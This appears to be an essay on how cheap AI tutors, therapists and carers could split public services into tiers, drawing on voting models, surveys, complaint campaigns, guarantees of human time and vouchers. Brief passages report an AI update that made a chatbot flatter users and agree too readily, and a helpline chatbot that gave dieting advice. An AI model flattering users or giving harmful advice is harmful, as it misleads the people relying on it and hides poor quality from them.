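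Suppose 100 households each pay $4,000 a year in tax for a public school. If all of them use it, the school has $4,000 to spend on each. If the richest 20 go private but still pay the tax, it has $5,000 for each of the other 80. This transfers $1,000 to each of those families from the richest 20, even though everyone pays the same tax. In this model, the rich leave because the school's quality is modest, and the transfer would end if the school became good enough to bring them back.

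Besley and Coate's mechanism, in which rich families pay tax for public services they don't use, redistributes much less if the service is cheap AI. A rich family may transfer thousands of dollars by paying tax for a teacher it doesn't use, but only about $15 if the public service is a $15 software licence. The poor would gain more only if the government kept collecting the old tax and spent the savings on them.

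The rich can also vote to pay less. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, modelled a public service that competes with private providers and whose quality depends on a majority vote. Their later work on schools, *On the Political Economy of Educational Vouchers* (2012), makes similar assumptions. In that model, every household has one child and pays the same percentage of its income in tax, and a school's quality depends on its spending per pupil.

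In a hypothetical town, 100 voters are deciding whether to raise taxes for better schools. The poorest 35 use the public schools but need the money for rent. The middle 45 also use them and want more spent. If there are no private schools, the richest 20 want better public schools too, and the increase passes by 65 votes to 35. If those 20 send their children to private schools, they vote with the poorest and the increase fails by 55 to 45.

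Whether this coalition of rich and poor forms depends on how income affects support for school spending. A richer family wants a better school, but under an income tax it also pays more for each improvement. If the desire for a better school is stronger, support for spending rises with income among families who use public schools, and the rich and poor can outvote the middle. If the higher tax matters more, the poorer half wants more spending and the richer half wants less, as *Education and selective vouchers* explains. The voter with the median income then decides.

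In Besley and Coate's model, the remaining families gain because the school keeps its budget after the rich leave, but in Epple and Romano's model the rich may help to cut that budget. In the example of 100 households, voters could cut the school's budget by a fifth before spending per pupil fell below its original $4,000. After a larger cut, the remaining families would have a worse school than before the rich left, although they would also pay less tax.

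A proposal to replace some teachers with AI and cut taxes might appeal to the same coalition. Rich families wouldn't use the AI tier, and some poor families would need the money more than the teacher.

### Do private customers want less public spending?

In British surveys, people who had used private health care or schooling were less likely than others to want more public spending on those services. According to *Does the UK have a Private Welfare Class?* (Propper and Burchardt, 1999), 82 per cent of people with private medical insurance or recent private treatment wanted the government to spend more on the National Health Service (NHS) in 1994, compared with 90 per cent of others. The gap was larger for schools, with 63 per cent of parents who had ever sent a child to private school wanting more spending on state education, compared with 75 per cent of other parents. But private customers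 were also richer and more likely to vote Conservative, and another study that allowed for such differences found no strong link between private schooling and support for education spending.

To test whether using private health care changes people's views or whether people with different views choose it, Propper and Burchardt followed the same people from the early 1990s to 1995. Agreement that all health care should be free fell from 84 to 81 per cent among those who used private care during that time, and by almost the same amount among those who used only the NHS. Both groups became more likely to say it was unfair for people to pay for faster treatment, including those who had done so themselves. This is evidence against the idea that a few years of private care turn people against the public system.

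One reason may be that few Britons had left the NHS completely. Twenty-nine per cent of those who used a private dentist one year used an NHS dentist the next. Almost half of people with private insurance had recently stayed in an NHS hospital. A family that pays for a private tutor but keeps its child in a state school also has reason to care about both.

Less reassuringly, Hall and Preston found in *Public and private choice in UK health insurance* that having private insurance reduced support for public health spending. The estimated effect grew when they accounted for factors that influence both buying insurance and opinions on spending. If people buy insurance because they think the NHS is underfunded, for instance, a simple comparison of people with and without insurance would understate the effect.

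Evidence from Spain offers some support for this. In *Is there a 'Secession of the Wealthy'?*, Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet (2008) used a survey of 15,000 people in Catalonia, about a fifth of whom bought their own private insurance. Almost 9 per cent of buyers thought the public health system should be completely changed, compared with 5 per cent of everyone surveyed. The link remained when they allowed for income, health and the price of insurance, and when they modelled the purchase and the opinion together. But people who want to change the system completely may want more spent on it, so this is a poor measure of opposition to public spending.

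In *Does voluntary health insurance reduce the use of and the willingness to finance…*, Kullberg, Blomqvist and Winblad (2021) asked Swedes directly about taxes. They found no difference between people with and without private insurance in their willingness to pay for public care. Most privately insured Swedes still used the public system.

Two votes in California give some support to Epple and Romano. School districts there needed two thirds of the vote to borrow money. In 2000 Californians voted first on lowering that share to 50 per cent, then on lowering it to 55 per cent. Brunner and Ross (2009), in *Is the Median Voter Decisive?*, compared the two results in each district to work out whose wishes voters expected to prevail. The results were consistent with a decisive voter at about the 35th to 40th percentile of income, below the median, as expected if some richer voters side with the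 poor.

But private schools can't explain much of this. Only about 3 per cent of all households had a child in one, and many of those weren't rich. Older voters and others without school-age children were a much larger group with little personal interest in school spending.

Inequality can also raise school spending. *Income Inequality, the Median Voter, and the Support for Public Education* followed American school districts from 1970 to 2000 and attributed 12 to 22 per cent of the growth in local school spending to rising inequality. When the rich earn more, they pay a larger share of the tax, so better schools cost the median voter less.

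Private alternatives may also change which public services the rich will support. In *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, Busemeyer and Iversen (2020) used a 2006 survey of up to 20 OECD countries to compare pensions, which people can also buy privately, with unemployment insurance, which they mostly can't. Some countries aim these benefits mainly at people on low incomes.

| Public benefit | Poorer people who want more spending | Richer people who want more spending |
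|---|---|---|
| Pensions, weakly aimed at the poor | 66% | 45% |
| Pensions, strongly aimed at the poor | 69% | 62% |
| Unemployment benefits, weakly aimed at the poor | 34% | 22% |
| Unemployment benefits, strongly aimed at the poor | 35% | 15% |

Richer people were less willing to increase spending on unemployment benefits that went mainly to the poor, but more willing to increase spending on pensions that did. Busemeyer and Iversen explain that people with private pensions don't want to pay for a generous public one as well, but still want a safety net in case they become poor. Countries differ in many other ways, and people who want "more" spending may start from very different levels.

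Rich families who bought human teaching and care privately might still support a basic public service. But that service wouldn't have to employ many people, and the cheapest version would be a chatbot.

The evidence suggests that people who buy private services become somewhat less committed to public spending, but not that they revolt against it. In Britain and Sweden, most of them still used the public service. A two-tier system would be more dangerous politically if rich families left the public service completely, which is easier with a private school than with private health insurance.

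### What is different about AI

People can complain only about problems they notice. Every passenger notices when a train is three hours late, but therapy and teaching are partly credence goods, meaning services whose quality is hard to judge even after using them. The Turkish pupils who practised with plain ChatGPT had excellent practice scores but learned less, so their parents would have had little sign of a problem until the exam.

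Children can also give up on an AI tutor without anyone hearing about it. In the American reading trials, more than a third of the children left to work alone never opened the program. If a school pays for each licence whether or not a child uses it, the company, like Nigeria's railways, loses nothing when users stay away. A school could give the company a reason to care by paying according to use or, better, according to what pupils remember later.

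Other features of AI could make voice stronger. A fault in a popular model quickly becomes news because it affects millions of people, rather than the one classroom affected by a bad teacher. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users posted absurd examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which also benefited people who hadn't complained. But users noticed because the flattery was extreme, and a tutor that praised them only slightly too much might please them for years.

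Rich and poor people may also use the same model. StudentBench did not find that expensive AI tutors taught better than cheap ones, so a rich family may have little reason to buy a more expensive one. If a lawyer's daughter and a cleaner's son have the same tutor, the lawyer's complaint can improve it for both. Hirschman's problem would then be much smaller, because the demanding customers would not have left.

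This works only if the two families want the same improvements. A keen teenager may complain that the tutor explains too slowly, while a struggling ten-year-old needs it to slow down. A company may also respond only to paying customers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company brought the older model back within days, but only for paying subscribers.

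AI makes complaining easier too. A parent who struggles with written English can ask a chatbot to write a formal letter and explain how to appeal. That should help poorer families most, since richer ones already know how to write such letters or can pay someone who does. But a school district with time to read 200 letters a month may receive 2,000. If it uses AI to answer them, a complaint may get a polite reply without any official learning about the problem.

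### What complaints have achieved so far

Public pressure has already changed or closed AI services, mostly after serious harm or the fear of it. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. Several families had sued the company, including a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. Lawsuits are a powerful way to press for quality, but they require a provable injury, and a parent would find it hard to sue because a child learned less than she could have.

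Such victories don't always restore human service, as an older case shows. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline soon after the staff had voted to form a union, but it still offered a chatbot called Tessa. An activist then published dieting advice that Tessa had given her. The charity took the chatbot offline but didn't reopen the helpline.

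Governments have also found it easier to restrict AI than to pay for people. Seven American states have banned AI therapy in some form, and New York City has announced a one-year ban on generative AI for its younger pupils. A ban costs governments almost nothing, while hiring enough therapists to fill the gap would cost a great deal. Public pressure can fail, too. California's governor vetoed a ban that the legislature had passed almost unanimously, and the U.S. Department of Education did not change its AI grant policy after people warned that pupils would lose time with teachers.

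Polls suggest many people dislike the idea of AI replacing human care. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 79 per cent of American adults said they wouldn't want to use an AI chatbot for mental health support. Few people had used a modern chatbot by then, so opinions may have changed. The AI users in Wheeler's 2026 survey were much less willing to hand over mental health support to AI than learning, so a campaign to keep human therapists would probably be more popular than one to keep human tutors.

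A poll about what people would accept for themselves doesn't measure how much tax they would pay so that others could see a human. Nor do the campaigns, since most asked governments or companies to stop doing something. The forecast depends more on whether voters will pay for human service, and the cost varies greatly with what the government promises.

### Guaranteeing time with a person

A government could give everyone a right to a certain amount of human attention. Suppose every pupil got an hour a week with a human tutor, in groups of four, for 36 weeks a year. At $40 an hour, this would cost $360 per pupil, or about 3 per cent of average government spending per pupil in the OECD. A country with five million pupils would spend $1.8 billion a year and need 50,000 tutors teaching 25 hours a week.

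The law would have to specify the group size as well as the hours. Otherwise a school could meet the guarantee by putting 80 pupils in a hall with one teacher.

For the same money, the government could give four hours a week to the quarter of pupils who are furthest behind. The tutoring trials suggest that this would help more, since keen pupils can learn a lot from AI alone. But it would give nothing to most middle-income families, who are the main supporters of school spending in Epple and Romano's model. The pension survey suggests that richer voters might accept a service aimed at the poor, but it doesn't show that middle-income voters would. Giving every pupil an hour, with extra hours for those who fall behind, would be politically safer but more expensive.

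In elder care, a guaranteed half-hour visit every day would cost about $4,600 a year at $25 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the cost of 41 hours a week, the OECD's benchmark for severe needs. The visit would ensure that a person checked on someone whom machines helped for the rest of the day, though it couldn't replace full care.

The US government could not yet keep a similar promise for therapy, because the country has far too few therapists. It would have to train more first, or limit the promise to patients who had tried a chatbot and not improved.

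### Hiring more people

Governments can increase the supply of human service by hiring and training more teachers and carers. This would cost less if AI left many graduates looking for work. If few workers were available, government hiring would push up pay and take some workers from private employers.

Human service can look less affordable than it is, because incomes can rise along with its cost. IPPR, a British think tank, quotes Baumol's warning that governments may deny people vital services "because they appear to be unaffordable, when in fact they are not". But even if a country can afford these services, its government may not collect enough tax to fund them. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a government that relies mainly on taxing wages will struggle to pay its teachers unless it taxes profits more.

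Public hiring is also slow to reverse, because only a small share of any workforce retires each year. If a government hired 50,000 tutors and then found that AI could do their work, it would have to dismiss people or keep paying for jobs it no longer needed.

Spending more on public services can bring back some of the families who left. *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools* studied a reform that gave some public schools more money. When a public school received an extra $1,000 per pupil, a small private school next door became 4.8 percentage points more likely to close within six years, from a base of 16 per cent. Families who return bring their complaints with them, which Hirschman saw as a source of pressure to improve. But some pupils who switched may have ended up in worse schools, according to the study.

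### Vouchers

A voucher lets families spend public money on a service they choose. It could help more families afford private human teaching, but it could also encourage the most demanding parents to leave public schools.

Epple and Romano found that a school voucher can leave more money for each pupil who stays in public school, if the voucher is worth less than a public school place costs and enough families switch because of it. Suppose a place costs $10,000, a voucher is worth $5,000, and 10 of a town's 100 children already go to private school.

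| | 15 children switch | 5 children switch |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on children who switch | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Spent on children already in private school | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Change in money for each child who stays | +$333 | −$294 |

The model predicts no voucher for the United States as a whole, because incomes vary so much that too many rich families would collect the money for schools they already use. It predicts one for Denmark, where incomes are more equal and a national voucher exists. In California, only 30 per cent of voters supported a proposed voucher worth $4,000, about half of what the state's public schools spent per pupil.

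The calculation leaves out complaints. In the first case, the school has $333 more for each child who stays, but it may have lost the 15 families who would have checked how it spent the money.

An ordinary school voucher doesn't guarantee a human teacher either. In Texas, families can use vouchers at most of Alpha's private campuses, where software teaches the core subjects. A government that wanted to keep human teaching common could instead offer pupils who stay in public schools vouchers that pay only for human tutoring. Their parents would still have a reason to complain when those schools got worse. But if tutors were scarce, the vouchers would mostly raise tutors' fees, making it harder for families just above the vouchers' income limit to hire one.
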